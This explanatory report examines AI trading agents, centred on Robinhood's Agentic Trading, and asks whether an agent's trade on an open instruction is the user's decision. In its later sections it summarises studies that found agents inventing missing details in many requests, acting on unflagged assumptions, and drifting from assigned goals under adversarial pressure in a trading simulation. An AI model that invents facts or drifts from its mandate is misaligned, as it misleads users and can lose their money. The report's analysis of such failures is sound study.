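# When an AI agent's trade is the user's instruction and when it is the agent's own investment decision

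## How a request to an AI agent becomes a trade

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions for a person as well as answering questions. Brokers and crypto exchanges now let customers give an agent money and a goal. Suppose a user puts $10,000 in a wallet, connects an agent to it and types one instruction, "manage this wallet and seize the best opportunities". While the user is asleep, the agent spends $2,000 on a crypto token the user has never heard of, and by morning the token has lost half its value.

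A regulator, a court or a broker's complaints desk may have to decide whether the user chose to buy that token. The user supplied the money and gave the instruction, which did not rule the token out. But the user could not have named the token at bedtime, and only learned of the purchase afterwards. Whoever decides needs to know how the instruction turned into an order.

### Orders, mandates and keys

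An order is an instruction that names the asset, direction and amount of a trade, such as "buy ten shares of Ford". The instruction in the example names none of these. It is an open goal, which states a result to pursue and leaves the choice of trades to the agent. The goal, any limits the user sets, the assets the user permits and the duration of the arrangement make up the mandate, which is everything the user has authorised. Most mandates permit more than one trade, and discretion is the power to choose among them. An order for ten Ford shares leaves the agent very little discretion (perhaps over the exact minute, and so the exact price), while "Seize the best opportunities" leaves nearly every choice to the agent.

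The question of who has discretion over a trade is older than software. Customers keep that discretion when they phone a broker and dictate an order, but give it to a manager when they sign a management contract. Lawyers also call the broker and the manager agents, because each has authority to act for someone else. In this report they are "legal agents", and "agent" alone always means the software.

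A brokerage account holds a customer's cash and securities at a licensed firm, which passes the customer's orders to the market. The firm checks who is giving the order and whether the money is there, and it can refuse. A crypto wallet can work without such a firm. It is a program or device that stores a signing key, which is a long secret number, and uses it to sign transactions. Each key belongs to an address on a blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency, which records how many tokens each address holds. The network checks that the signature matches the address and that the balance covers the payment, but it cannot check who signed or what they intended.

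A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a program that offers it a list of tools, which are operations the program can carry out, such as fetching a price or placing an order. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, in a fixed format with the details filled in, the program runs the operation and feeds the result back to the model as new text. This repeats until the model's output contains no more requests. In the 3 a.m. trade, perhaps no one had thought of the token or the $2,000 amount, or written them down, until the model put them in a tool request.

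### One trade through Robinhood

The American broker Robinhood, a well-documented case, announced its Agentic Trading product on 27 May 2026 (Robinhood, 2026), and Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026) reported it the same day. The product launched in May, though later accounts are unclear about the date. A September post by Robinhood (2026) put the launch in May in one paragraph and "this summer" in another, and Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* described the addition of crypto as the roll-out of the whole service. Webull, Public, eToro and Coinbase offer related services.

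To trade through Robinhood, the user starts with another company's AI model, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok. The model connects to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents connect to outside apps and services. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, which supplies a list of tools in a standard form. Any agent that follows the standard can read the list and call the tools, so Robinhood does not have to build a separate connection for every model. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the user adds the address of its MCP server to the AI app and then logs in to Robinhood to authorise the connection.

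During that login, Robinhood prompts the user to open a separate agentic account. The user must already have an ordinary individual account in good standing and must open the new one on a desktop computer. The user then moves $10,000 into the new account, which serves as the wallet in the example. The agent can trade only in that account, but it can read the account numbers, positions, balances and order histories of all the user's Robinhood accounts, as well as the user's watchlists. An agent with a mandate over $10,000 may therefore consider other savings that the user never mentioned to it when it chooses trades.

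The next step is choosing what to buy. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools for shares, which let an agent take a snapshot of the portfolio and its buying power, get live quotes for up to 20 symbols at a time, look up a company's ticker, and check whether a share is open for trading. The crypto tools presumably follow the same pattern. Robinhood's server supplies prices and balances, but none of the listed tools recommends anything, so the model makes the selection.

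Two more tools simulate the order, returning any warnings, and place it. Robinhood does not say that an agent must run the simulation first. In its launch announcement, Robinhood promised that agents would preview orders with customers "when appropriate", and in its help pages it warns that an agent told to act without asking can trade without confirmation. In its own in-app agent, Robinhood turns on per-trade approval by default, so the user confirms each trade before it is sent. But for outside agents, the approval setting is still reaching customers in stages, according to the comparison site Finder.

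Suppose the user in the example has told the agent not to ask before trading. An outside agent must also be running at 3 a.m., so the user has left it on or scheduled it. The agent reads some prices, the model selects the token, and the agent places the order. Robinhood treats it as an order on the account and lists it in the activity feed and order history. The user gets a push notification only after the trade. The user can disconnect the agent with one tap, but this only prevents later trades. Robinhood also offers to help with disputes by comparing what the customer asked for with what the agent did. That would help if the customer had asked for Ford and got General Motors, but it is hard to see what the comparison could settle when the instruction was "seize the best opportunities" and the agent chose a token.

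In May the agent could not have bought the token, because the product covered only shares. Robinhood then added options, and in August it began adding crypto for eligible users. By November, according to Finder's report on Robinhood's documentation, an agent could place orders for options, crypto and "long" equities, which are shares the customer owns outright, not borrowed shares sold to bet on a fall in price. It could not combine several options in one order, or transfer, lend or stake crypto (staking means locking up tokens to earn a reward). Crypto trading was unavailable to residents of some states, including New York. Futures and event contracts were not yet available.

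Published figures for the number of accounts differ mostly because they come from different months. The Information reported more than 70,000 accounts for early July. By 29 September, Robinhood counted over 150,000 customers with such an account, about half a percent of its customers. Finder has since reported about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trading, attributing the figures to Robinhood. On the company's earnings call of 27 October, chief executive Vlad Tenev said agentic accounts held over $250 million in assets, according to the Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is roughly $1,250 to $1,700 per customer, so the $10,000 wallet is several times the average. The total is less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform.

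Robinhood says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) incorrectly reported this as agents "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. The figure comes to roughly 200 tool uses a day per customer, but looking up a share price counts as a tool use, so it doesn't show how many were trades.

### An agent that holds the key

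The same instruction can reach the market without a broker. If the user gives the agent the signing key to a crypto wallet, the agent can build a transaction, sign it and send it to a decentralised exchange, a program on the blockchain that swaps one token for another. The network treats the signature as the user's own. No firm checks the order, offers a preview or sends a notification, unless someone has built those functions into the wallet software. The user cannot simply disconnect the agent, because a key it has copied keeps working. The only sure remedy is to move the remaining tokens to a new address before the agent moves them. Robinhood's agents cannot transfer crypto out of the account, whereas an agent with a bare key can authorise any payment the balance will cover. Developers can build wallets that cap spending or permit only certain addresses, but the user has to set up any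 such limit in advance. The instruction leaves the same choices open with or without a broker, and the model picks the token in both cases. The broker's presence changes who could have stopped the trade and who has a record of it.

### Two statements about who decides

Robinhood describes the customer's role in two ways on the same help page. Under the risks heading, it tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours", but in the disclosure at the bottom, it says they connect an agent "to automate investment decisions and order placement".

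Suppose an investment decision means choosing what to buy, how much and when. If a product automates investment decisions, software makes those choices, and the customer did not decide to buy the token at 3 a.m. If the customer did decide, the product automated only the placing of the order. But Robinhood says the product automates order placement as well as the decisions. So unless "decision" has two meanings, it can't be true both that the product automates investment decisions and that the customer made this one.

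Both statements can be true if "yours" in the second means only that the customer answers for the trade, whoever chose it. A shop owner can answer for everything the shop's buyer orders without having chosen any of it, and just before the second statement Robinhood writes that the customer is "ultimately responsible" for the agent's trades. They can also both be true if the customer decided on the strategy and each trade merely follows from it. This reading fits a customer who tells the agent to buy $100 of a named share whenever it falls 2% in a day, which is one of Robinhood's sample prompts. It fits the token poorly, since nobody could have worked out the token from the words "seize the best opportunities".

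Robinhood's other wording sometimes treats the decisions as the customer's and sometimes as the agent's. The disclosure that mentions automation also disclaims liability for "agent-generated decisions", a phrase that would be odd if every decision were the customer's. Robinhood classes the agentic account as self-directed, yet at launch it told customers that the product "operates differently from traditional self-directed investing". The 2025 version of Robinhood's *Crypto Customer Agreement* shows more clearly what self-direction ordinarily involves. The customer gives directions, appoints the platform as legal agent to carry them out, and authorises the transactions alone or through an "authorized delegate". The purchase of the token fits that scheme only if the model's output counts as the customer's direction or the agent counts as the customer's delegate. The most candid wording is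 in Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which set terms for employees who tested the in-app agent before release. Under that agreement, "trades you did not individually anticipate" still bind the account.

The meaning a regulator or court adopts can affect which licence a firm needs, what duties it owes and who bears a loss. Choosing investments for clients as a business generally requires a different licence from carrying out their orders. Robinhood separates the two: a registered investment adviser in the group runs its managed portfolios, while its broker-dealer provides Agentic Trading. A firm with discretion over a client's money also normally owes the client duties of care in choosing investments, while a broker that only executes orders owes fewer duties. If the 3 a.m. purchase was the user's own decision, no manager has breached these duties and the user bears the $1,000 loss, as Robinhood's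 terms provide. If the agent made an investment decision, the next questions are which firm, if any, was managing the money and whether it had the licence to do so. According to Roberts, Robinhood says that hosting agents is not financial advice and likens relying on one to asking the internet or a friend. That comparison fits an agent that suggests a token better than one that buys it, and Roberts considers it unclear who would be legally liable.

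## Listing the choices an instruction leaves open

Working out whose decision the 3 a.m. purchase was starts with listing every choice the trade required and checking which ones the user's instruction had already settled. Twelve choices cover most trades. Four concern the mandate: the goal, the risk the user accepts, the horizon (how long the money can stay invested) and the permitted assets. Five make up the order: the asset, the direction (buy or sell), the size, the timing and the price. The other three are the venue, whether to borrow, and the exit (when to sell again).

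Each choice is fixed, bounded or open. A choice is fixed if the user's words, read together with facts the agent can look up, leave only one possible value. It is bounded if the words exclude some values but leave several. For example, "no more than $500 a trade" bounds the size. A choice is open if the words exclude nothing. This classification should use only what the user and the agent could have known when the user gave the instruction, because a purchase that has already happened tends to look like the obvious reading of the instruction.

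The same instruction can leave a choice open for one user but not for another, depending on context. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when the request and its context together cannot determine one intended sequence of actions. "Sell half my stock" specifies what to sell and how much if the user owns only Ford shares. If the user owns shares in five companies, it could mean selling half of each holding, or all of two holdings and part of a third.

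The platform also narrows some choices. Robinhood originally limited agents to shares, but that limit was not evidence that the user had chosen shares.

### Four instructions compared

Three of the sample prompts on Robinhood's overview page leave the agent different amounts of choice. One is to buy $100 of a stock, ROAR, every time it falls 2% or more in a day. Another is to build a portfolio of 20% ROAR and 80% HMNI. The third is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". The table covers these prompts and the wallet instruction, and assumes a Robinhood account that cannot borrow.

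| Choice | $100 of ROAR after each 2% daily fall | Rebalance to 20% ROAR, 80% HMNI | Little-known companies in the AI supply chain | "Manage this wallet and seize the best opportunities" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fixed: follow the rule | Fixed: reach the weights | Bounded: represent the theme | Open: "best" has no measure |
| Risk accepted | Bounded: one stock, up to the balance | Fixed by the weights | Open | Open |
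| Horizon | Fixed: until cancelled | Bounded: once or repeatedly | Open | Open |
| Permitted assets | Fixed | Fixed | Bounded by the theme | Open: whatever the platform offers |
| Asset | Fixed | Fixed | Bounded by the theme | Open |
| Direction | Fixed: buy | Fixed by current holdings | Fixed: buy | Open |
| Size | Fixed: $100 | Fixed by current holdings | Bounded by the balance | Bounded by the balance |
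| Timing | Bounded: after a fall | Open | Open | Open |
| Price | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Venue | Fixed by the platform | Fixed by the platform | Fixed by the platform | Fixed by the platform |
| Borrowing | Fixed by the account | Fixed by the account | Fixed by the account | Fixed by the account |
| Exit | Fixed: no sales | Fixed: sell only to reach the weights | Open | Open |

The first prompt comes close to a fixed rule, which states the exact condition and the exact trade in advance. But "in 1 day" has more than one meaning. Suppose ROAR closes at $100, climbs to $103 the next morning and then slips to $100.50. It is now 2.4% below the day's high but 0.5% above the previous close, so the prompt requires a purchase if the drop is measured from the high and forbids one if it is measured from the close. Robinhood's quote tool supplies the previous close, so an agent will probably measure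 from there, although the user never said so. Adding "from the previous close" to the prompt would remove the ambiguity.

The rebalancing prompt leaves the arithmetic to the agent, but this involves no discretion. If the account holds $5,000 of each stock, the agent must sell $3,000 of ROAR and buy $3,000 of HMNI. However, "my portfolio" is ambiguous because the agent can also read the user's other accounts. Suppose the user has $10,000 in the agentic account and $30,000 of HMNI in another. If "my portfolio" means the agentic account, the agent should hold $2,000 of ROAR and $8,000 of HMNI there. If it means everything the user owns, the total is $40,000, the target for ROAR is $8,000, and the agentic account should hold $8,000 of ROAR and $2,000 of HMNI. The marks in the table are based on the first reading.

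In the supply-chain prompt, the user has chosen a theme and a direction. The agent must decide whether a copper mine or an electricity company belongs to the AI supply chain, how obscure a company must be to count as "little-known", how many companies to buy and how much of each. The user presumably wants to learn the names from the agent, so it would be odd to say that the user had already chosen the companies.

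The wallet instruction itself specifies none of these choices. The platform and the account determine where the agent trades and whether it can borrow, and the balance limits how much it can spend. But an agent that holds the signing key can also choose the exchange. Robinhood's terms for employees who tested its in-app agent also allowed margin accounts, in which the customer can borrow to invest. In such an account, an instruction that doesn't mention borrowing leaves that choice open, and the agent can spend, and the user can lose, more than $10,000.

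### Where execution becomes ownership

People in finance usually treat timing, price and venue as matters of execution, separate from the decision about what to own. American broker rules also treat discretion over time and price separately from other discretion. Software can have only this narrower discretion. *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (2026) tests language models on parent orders, large orders that a trader splits into smaller ones. The model receives the asset, the total amount and whether to buy or sell. It plans how to spread the trading over a long period, then adjusts the plan to recent market conditions.

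A choice is part of execution as long as every option the instruction allows leaves the user with the same assets, in about the same amounts and at about the same cost. Suppose the user asks for $2,000 of Ford stock this month "when the price looks good", and the agent places an order to buy at 5% below the market price. If the price never falls that far, the user ends the month with cash instead of the stock because of the price the agent chose.

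A small technical obstacle can have the same effect. Robinhood's tools let an agent check whether it can buy a fraction of a share. If ROAR costs $130 and trades only in whole shares, an agent told to spend $100 on it can skip the purchase, spend $130 or buy shares in a similar company, none of which was in the instruction. Skipping or overspending changes the size of the trade, and buying a similar company changes the asset.

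The survey *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026) separates deciding what to trade from controlling how the trade is executed, and puts research on interpreting incomplete trading instructions under execution. That is fair when the missing detail is the order type, but an agent that fills in a missing stock or amount has made part of the investment decision. Published research often does not describe this step. Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 trading systems in *Agentic Trading* and found that execution semantics, the rules by which a system's decisions become completed trades, were reported for only 47.

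Recent definitions of agentic trading rest on the same distinction. *The Agentic ETF* (Singh, 2026) defines it as a process in which a software agent reads the market, reasons over varied data, forms an investment decision and executes it on a recurring schedule, without a human approving each trade. For Singh, its defining property is "the delegation of judgment, not merely execution". In ordinary algorithmic trading, Singh argues, a person or a fixed model decides what to trade and the algorithm only executes that decision. Robo-advisers, which are automated portfolio services, typically hold set proportions of passive funds and rebalance them mechanically. Singh writes for Scalar Field, which sells infrastructure for trading agents and so has an interest in presenting them as a new category. The distinction does not depend on the company's product, however.

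Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, defines a related field more broadly than Singh, to cover software that can start or materially shape a transaction under delegated authority. Even a simple script that can move money may qualify. An agent following the 2% rule would meet Gong's definition but not Singh's, because it acts with the user's authority but exercises almost no judgment. Gong also points out that delegation runs in layers, from the user to the agent and on to a model, a data provider or a wallet operator, and asks whether every material step stayed within the mandate. That test is demanding under the 2% rule, but hardly any purchase could fall outside a mandate to "seize the best opportunities", so passing it in that case does little to show who chose the token.

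A single product feature can cover both kinds of instruction. Robinhood's planned Loops feature turns a strategy into a standing instruction, and it comes with two examples. One checks the market each morning and trades when certain conditions are met, which could be a fixed rule if the user specifies the conditions and the trade exactly. The other looks for opportunities overnight, which is an open goal that runs on a timer.

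### Counting the open choices, then weighing them

One rough measure of discretion is the number of trades the instruction permits. If the agent can buy any of 8 tokens, in any of 4 sizes, at any of 24 hours, the instruction permits 8 × 4 × 24 = 768 trades. The base-2 logarithm of that count, about 9.6, is the discretion in bits, or the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one trade. A complete order permits only one trade, so it leaves 0 bits. Bits are convenient because they add up across choices. In this example, the token contributes 3 bits, the size 2 and the hour about 4.6.

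But this count treats every option as equally different from every other, so it absurdly makes the hour the agent's biggest decision. Choosing among a thousand moments in one quiet minute counts as about 10 bits, though it may change the price by a fraction of a cent, while choosing between a savings-like fund and a volatile token counts as 1 bit.

A better measure is how far the result can move when one choice varies across its permitted values and the others stay fixed. Suppose the trade could be $500, $1,000, $1,500 or $2,000, and plausible results over the next week range from a 40% gain for the best token to a 50% loss for the worst. With $2,000 invested, the choice of token moves the result from a gain of $800 to a loss of $1,000, a spread of $1,800. If the agent picks the worst token, the choice of size moves the loss from $250 to $1,000, a spread of $750. If prices vary by about 2%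 over the day, the choice of hour moves the result by roughly $40 on $2,000.

| Choice | Permitted values | Bits | Spread of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 8 | 3.0 | $1,800 |
| Size | 4 | 2.0 | $750 |
| Hour | 24 | 4.6 | $40 |

The token now ranks first. These figures are invented. In a real case, the spread has to come from forecasts that someone could have made before the trade, because hindsight can make a reckless choice look trivial if the token happened not to move. The spreads also cannot simply be added up, because the choices interact. The hour, for example, matters much more for a token that can halve overnight. The spreads still show which open choices deserve attention. Price is open in all four columns of the table of sample prompts, but under the 2% rule it usually makes a difference of only cents per purchase.

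### What "best" leaves out

An agent cannot tell which of two investments is "best" until someone says how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the agent has narrowed the choice to two assets. Over a year, asset A has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, while asset B has an expected return of 15% and a standard deviation of 40%. The standard deviation measures how widely returns scatter around the expected one, so B is much riskier than A.

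A standard way to trade one against the other is to give each asset a score, called its utility:

U = m − (g/2) × s²

Here m is the expected return, s is the standard deviation, so that s² is the variance, and g measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The scores are:

- A: 0.08 − (g/2) × 0.01 = 0.08 − 0.005g
- B: 0.15 − (g/2) × 0.16 = 0.15 − 0.08g

A and B score the same when 0.07 = 0.075g, at a g of about 0.93. B is best for an investor whose g is lower, and A is best if it is higher. An investor with a g of 0.5 scores A at 7.75% and B at 11%. An investor with a g of 3 scores A at 6.5% and B at minus 9%, so would rather hold cash that earns nothing than put everything into B.

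Taking "best" to mean the highest expected return also assumes a risk preference, because it sets g to zero. Few people have that preference about their savings. It would put the whole $10,000 into B even if B's expected return were only slightly above A's. How to split the money between A and B also depends on g. If the two returns are uncorrelated, the formula puts about 47% of the wallet (roughly $4,700) in B for an investor with g of 1, and about 20% (roughly $2,000) for an investor with g of 3. "Best" has a clear meaning without g only when one asset offers at least as much return as the others for no more risk. The formula is a simplification, since people may care about large losses or about when they need the money, but a richer formula would need more information from the user.

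So an agent told only "best" must supply g, even if its output never mentions risk. It usually supplies the forecasts of m and s as well. Models do have tendencies to draw on. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets out a way to recover them from the probabilities a model gives to the answers "A" and "B" when choosing between two portfolios, described, as above, by expected return and standard deviation. It cautions that a preference recovered this way may not carry over to other kinds of decision. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave models a standard risk questionnaire and found that default profiles differed from model to model. When they assigned a model an age, a level of wealth or investment experience, its profile shifted. This suggests that even a little information from the user can displace part of the default.

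The user can also supply g directly. *InvestAlign* (2025) calculates a person's risk aversion by asking what chance of winning a prize, with nothing otherwise, they would value as much as a given sum for certain. Before its first trade, an agent could similarly ask whether the user would put the money into a one-year bet that gains 50% or loses 20% at even odds, or leave it in cash that earns nothing. The bet has an expected return of 15% and a standard deviation of 35%, so under the formula a user who refuses it has a g above about 2.4 and should not put the whole wallet into B.

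### From mandate to specification

Before an agent can trade on a user's mandate, someone or something has to turn it into a specification precise enough to act on. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls this translation one of the first places where delegation can fail.

The most detailed model of the step comes from Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, a study published in October and set in Switzerland, Germany and Austria. A client tells a wealth manager about their circumstances, the manager writes a specification for an AI system, and the system recommends a portfolio together with a level of service. The researchers compare four choices: the one that complete information would support (a⁰), the one that follows from what the client disclosed (aᴰ), the one that follows from the manager's specification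 (aᵀ) and the one the system actually issues (aˣ). If F is the score under the objective that the client and manager really authorised, the total loss splits into three parts:

F(a⁰) − F(aˣ) = [F(a⁰) − F(aᴰ)] + [F(aᴰ) − F(aᵀ)] + [F(aᵀ) − F(aˣ)]

The brackets are the losses from disclosure, translation and execution. The equation is true by cancellation. A reviewer can use it to decide whether to check the client's answers, the manager's specification or the software, although a loss in one bracket can offset a gain in another.

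To illustrate the model, the researchers invented four clients: one had sold a business, one was drawing down a pension, one owed money in a foreign currency and one held too much of a single investment. They made eight cases by giving each client an original and a corrected debt. In each case, the system could pair one of three portfolios with one of three levels of service, or fall back on a reference service that held cash. Exchange rates and bond yields came from the European Central Bank, and the researchers made up the growth returns, preferences and fees. They then damaged the specification in controlled ways and let an optimiser follow it perfectly.

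When the researchers left out the client's debts, two of the eight recommendations broke the client's original requirement for ready cash. When they left out the manager's costs and staff limits, two exceeded the manager's capacity to supervise. The authorised specifications gave the client's interests a weight of 0.85 to 0.98 against the manager's. When the researchers passed on a weight of 0.35, four choices changed, but all four stayed within the original limits, so a check for broken limits would have missed them. For the client who had sold a business, the portfolio stayed the same and the service moved from standard to specialist. The execution loss was zero throughout, so testing whether the software followed its instructions would also have found nothing wrong.

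Even the authorised weights favoured the client less than a reader who saw only "90% client" would probably have expected. The study measured the client's results in units of 10% of initial wealth and the manager's in units of 1%, so at a client weight of 0.90, one euro for the manager counted as much as €1.11 for the client. In six of the eight cases, the system picked a more expensive service than the client's best option. That choice cost the client between €1,178 and €2,264 on the study's measure and gained the manager between €3,062 and €10,381.

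In a separate test of 96 runs, the researchers gave a language model complete specifications in three styles, ranging from ordinary professional prose to a formal account of the delegation. The model reached the prescribed result every time and withheld a recommendation whenever a required answer was unavailable. Because the researchers had supplied the list of required information, the calculators and the approval checks, the test shows that a model can follow a good specification and ask for missing answers, but not that it would notice a question missing from the list. The study used invented clients and ran each condition once, so it also cannot establish how often real managers make these errors.

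The user types eight words, and the wallet's agent both writes the specification and carries it out, so the translation loss and the execution loss arise in the same software. Kurz and colleagues leave responsibility for the specification with the manager, but the wallet has no person in that role at 3 a.m.

They also prove that if two clients give the system identical information but their best portfolios differ, no rule that picks a portfolio from that information alone can guarantee the best one for both. Better models cannot remove this limit. One user who types "seize the best opportunities" may need the money in the wallet for next month's rent, while another may not touch it for thirty years. Unless the agent asks, or finds the answer elsewhere, it has to guess when the user will need the money.

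### Vague limits, silent defaults and shifting goals

An instruction such as "don't take too much risk" or "keep positions small" can sound like a limit but exclude almost no trades. One simple check is whether two people who had never met the user would agree on whether a given trade broke the limit. They would agree about "no more than $500 in any one token", but they might disagree about whether $2,000 out of $10,000 is a small position. Under "keep positions small", then, size should still be listed as limited only by the balance. Institutions deal with this problem by writing an investment policy statement. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) uses one to constrain a group of agents that build portfolios across 18 asset classes.

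The limits on an agent's choices can also widen without the user doing anything. An open goal given to an agent on Robinhood in May let it choose only among shares, but by the autumn the same instruction could cover a token. The list should therefore record the platform's limits on the day of the trade, and should not treat options the platform added after the instruction was given as the user's choice.

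Silent defaults are values an agent supplies for open choices without telling the user. Some are harmless, and some are unnecessary guesses. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often act on assumed details they could have looked up. An agent can look up the balance or the previous close, but market feeds don't include g, and none of the tools Robinhood listed returns the user's risk tolerance.

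Experiments suggest that agents often fill such gaps themselves. *System 1 agents* (2026) tested a range of language-model agents on 174 requests that were each missing a required detail. The agents handled at most 5.7% of the requests correctly, and some invented the missing value in up to 62.1%. Even in the most accurate setting, agents invented it in 27.6%. The paper's own alternative design reported the gap in 86% to 94% of cases, so guessing is avoidable, though a paper's test of its own design may be biased in that design's favor.

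*Can Large Language Models Effectively Process and Execute Financial Trading Instructions?* (2024) found that the latest models of the time always asked a follow-up question when a trading instruction was incomplete, although one other model missed 43% of the gaps and all the models asked many needless questions. But an order has a known set of blanks, such as the price. When the user gives an open goal instead, the model fills the blanks itself by picking a token and an amount, and nothing prompts it to ask about risk. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested a more similar case, giving four families of open models planning problems in which a robot had been told only some of a person's goals. None of the models asked about the rest, though the prompts requested an answer in one go, which doesn't encourage questions.

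A reviewer can use the categories in *AgentHabit* (2026) to record how an agent dealt with a gap in its instructions. The reviewer finds the first missing fact that could change the result and notes whether the agent asked and waited, went ahead while asking, went ahead and flagged its assumption, went ahead without flagging it, or left out the part that depended on it. A flag tells the user that a choice exists, but the choice is still the agent's if the user is asleep when the flag appears.

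Finally, an agent may drift from the goal it was given. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift, had agents trade stocks in a simulation where profit conflicted with cutting emissions. Every agent drifted from its assigned goal under adversarial pressure, though a strongly worded goal reduced the drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer models resist drift better in the same simulation, but can still drift when they take over from a weaker model and are given the record of its behaviour. A user who changes models and keeps the old conversation may create a similar situation.

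Users change their minds too, often without meaning to issue an instruction. Suppose the user mentions on Tuesday that a friend made money on new tokens, and the agent buys one on Thursday. The remark might have widened the mandate or just been small talk. Under Robinhood's terms for its employee test, the agent also keeps a memory drawn from the user's account, holdings and earlier conversations, and this memory influences its later actions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* requires a mandate to come from the person's own act of authorisation. By that definition, a preference the agent has inferred from old trades is not part of the mandate, and a choice based on it should stay marked as open.

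## Choosing a test for whose decision a trade is

Two people can agree on every entry in the list of open choices and still disagree about whose decision the 3 a.m. purchase was, because they are applying different tests. Under the consent test, a trade is the decision of whoever authorised the delegation, so it matters that the user funded the wallet, connected the agent and told it not to ask. Under the content test, it is the decision of whoever settled what to buy or sell, so it matters that the user had never heard of the token. Under the control test, it is the decision of whoever could foresee and prevent it.

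### The three arguments

The consent test rests on three premises:

1. People who authorise someone or something to act for them adopt in advance every act within the limits they set.
2. The user authorised the agent to trade with the money in the wallet.
3. Buying the token was within the limits.

It follows that the user decided to buy the token. Robinhood takes this position. Under the terms in its *Put institutional power to work*, a customer who opens an agentic account authorises agents to "execute trades on your behalf". A Robinhood spokesperson told Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, that customers are "solely responsible" for how their agents are built and for what the agents do. Sophie Gerber, who heads the regulatory reporting company TRAction, told Adoni that people who give an agent permission are as responsible for its actions as if they had acted themselves.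 But the spokesperson's and Gerber's statements are about responsibility, and they imply that the user made the decision only when combined with premise 1.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives that premise some support. It describes the agent as a proxy whose authority comes entirely from the account holder, who can revoke it and cannot grant more power than the account already carries. On this view, the agent is another way to use an account, like a phone app. But the paper is about whether a platform may exclude such proxies, and a user's right to buy tokens through a proxy doesn't show that the user chose a particular token.

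The content test needs only two premises:

1. To make an investment decision is to settle which asset to buy or sell, and how much of it.
2. The user's instruction settled neither, and the model's output settled both.

So the agent made the decision. European and British regulators use a version of this test to classify services, and Singh's definition of agentic trading as delegated judgment is consistent with it. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, thinks some existing rules on algorithmic trading could apply when an agent may determine the price, quantity, timing or any other parameter of a trade. That criterion is broader than the content test, since it would cover an agent that chooses only the minute at which to trade.

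The control test runs as follows:

1. A trade belongs to whoever could foresee it and stop it.
2. The user could have capped the size of each trade, the platform could have refused the order, and the developer could have made the agent ask about risk.
3. All three could have foreseen that an agent with this instruction might buy something volatile.

So the purchase belongs to all three, unless premise 1 requires them to have foreseen this particular token, in which case it belongs to nobody. Aristidou expects responsibility in agentic finance to follow "capability, control and the ability to prevent harm", which is close to this test. Robinhood seems to anticipate it, because its terms deny that the company controls, supervises or monitors customers' agents. That may be true of the agents, but every order passes through Robinhood's systems, and the company decides which assets an agent can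 trade.

CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a blog post for investment professionals, opens with a portfolio that rebalances itself overnight and argues that the critical decision is now the design of the system, including its thresholds and limits, rather than the trade. In one of its examples, risk builds up in a portfolio although no single trade breaks a limit, so reviewing the trades one by one would miss the problem. The argument suits an investment firm, whose own staff set the thresholds. It fits the wallet example less well, because the user contributed eight words and a few account settings, and the developer and the platform designed the rest.

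### How exact must foresight be?

A dispute in Singapore bears on how much a person must have foreseen. In April 2017, a fault at the crypto exchange Quoine left almost no offers on its order book. Quoine's software calculated that some customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral, and it bought ether for them at whatever price was available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose programmer, a Mr Boonen, had set its program to offer ether at about 10 bitcoin each when there were few offers. Seven trades went through far above the market price before any human knew of them. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

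Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 had meant to profit from such mistakes. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) examined Mr Boonen's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price, and wrote the program to take advantage. He did not need to have foreseen the exact fault, because programmers "are not expected to be prophets". The test was not met, so the mistake gave Quoine no defence.

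The judges relied on consent to decide a separate question, whether the trades were valid. Both sides had chosen to trade through algorithms and had not bargained for a right to review the results, so the contracts bound them even though nobody had known the terms. In the same judgment, the judges used foresight to decide whether anyone had behaved badly.

### Weak and strong discretion

The content test is hardest to apply when an instruction sets a standard for choosing but leaves the choice to someone else. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed such instructions in *The Model of Rules* (1967), where he argued against the view, associated with H. L. A. Hart, that judges use their own discretion when legal rules don't settle a case. In his example, a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has to use judgment to compare the men's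 experience but can get the answer wrong, because the order sets the standard, and Dworkin calls this weak discretion. If the lieutenant says to take any five men, the sergeant has strong discretion, because the order sets no standard for the choice. Others can still criticise the choice as stupid or malicious, but not as disobedient.

Unlike the order to take the most experienced men, "Seize the best opportunities" sets an incomplete standard, because the user gave no attitude to risk and no date for needing the money. The agent has strong discretion over those two choices. Once it has made them, it has weak discretion in finding the token that scores highest, because it is using judgment to apply a standard. The agent is like a sergeant who decides what should count as experience before picking the most experienced men.

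Dworkin might well have disagreed with this reading. He held that when the rules run out, judges are still bound by principles, which they must weigh against one another. By analogy, "best" could mean best for this user, and the agent would be bound by the user's real circumstances even if it never learned them. It would then have only weak discretion throughout, and buying the token with next month's rent would be an error in carrying out the instruction. Clients expect roughly this of a human adviser, who would ask whether they needed the money for rent.

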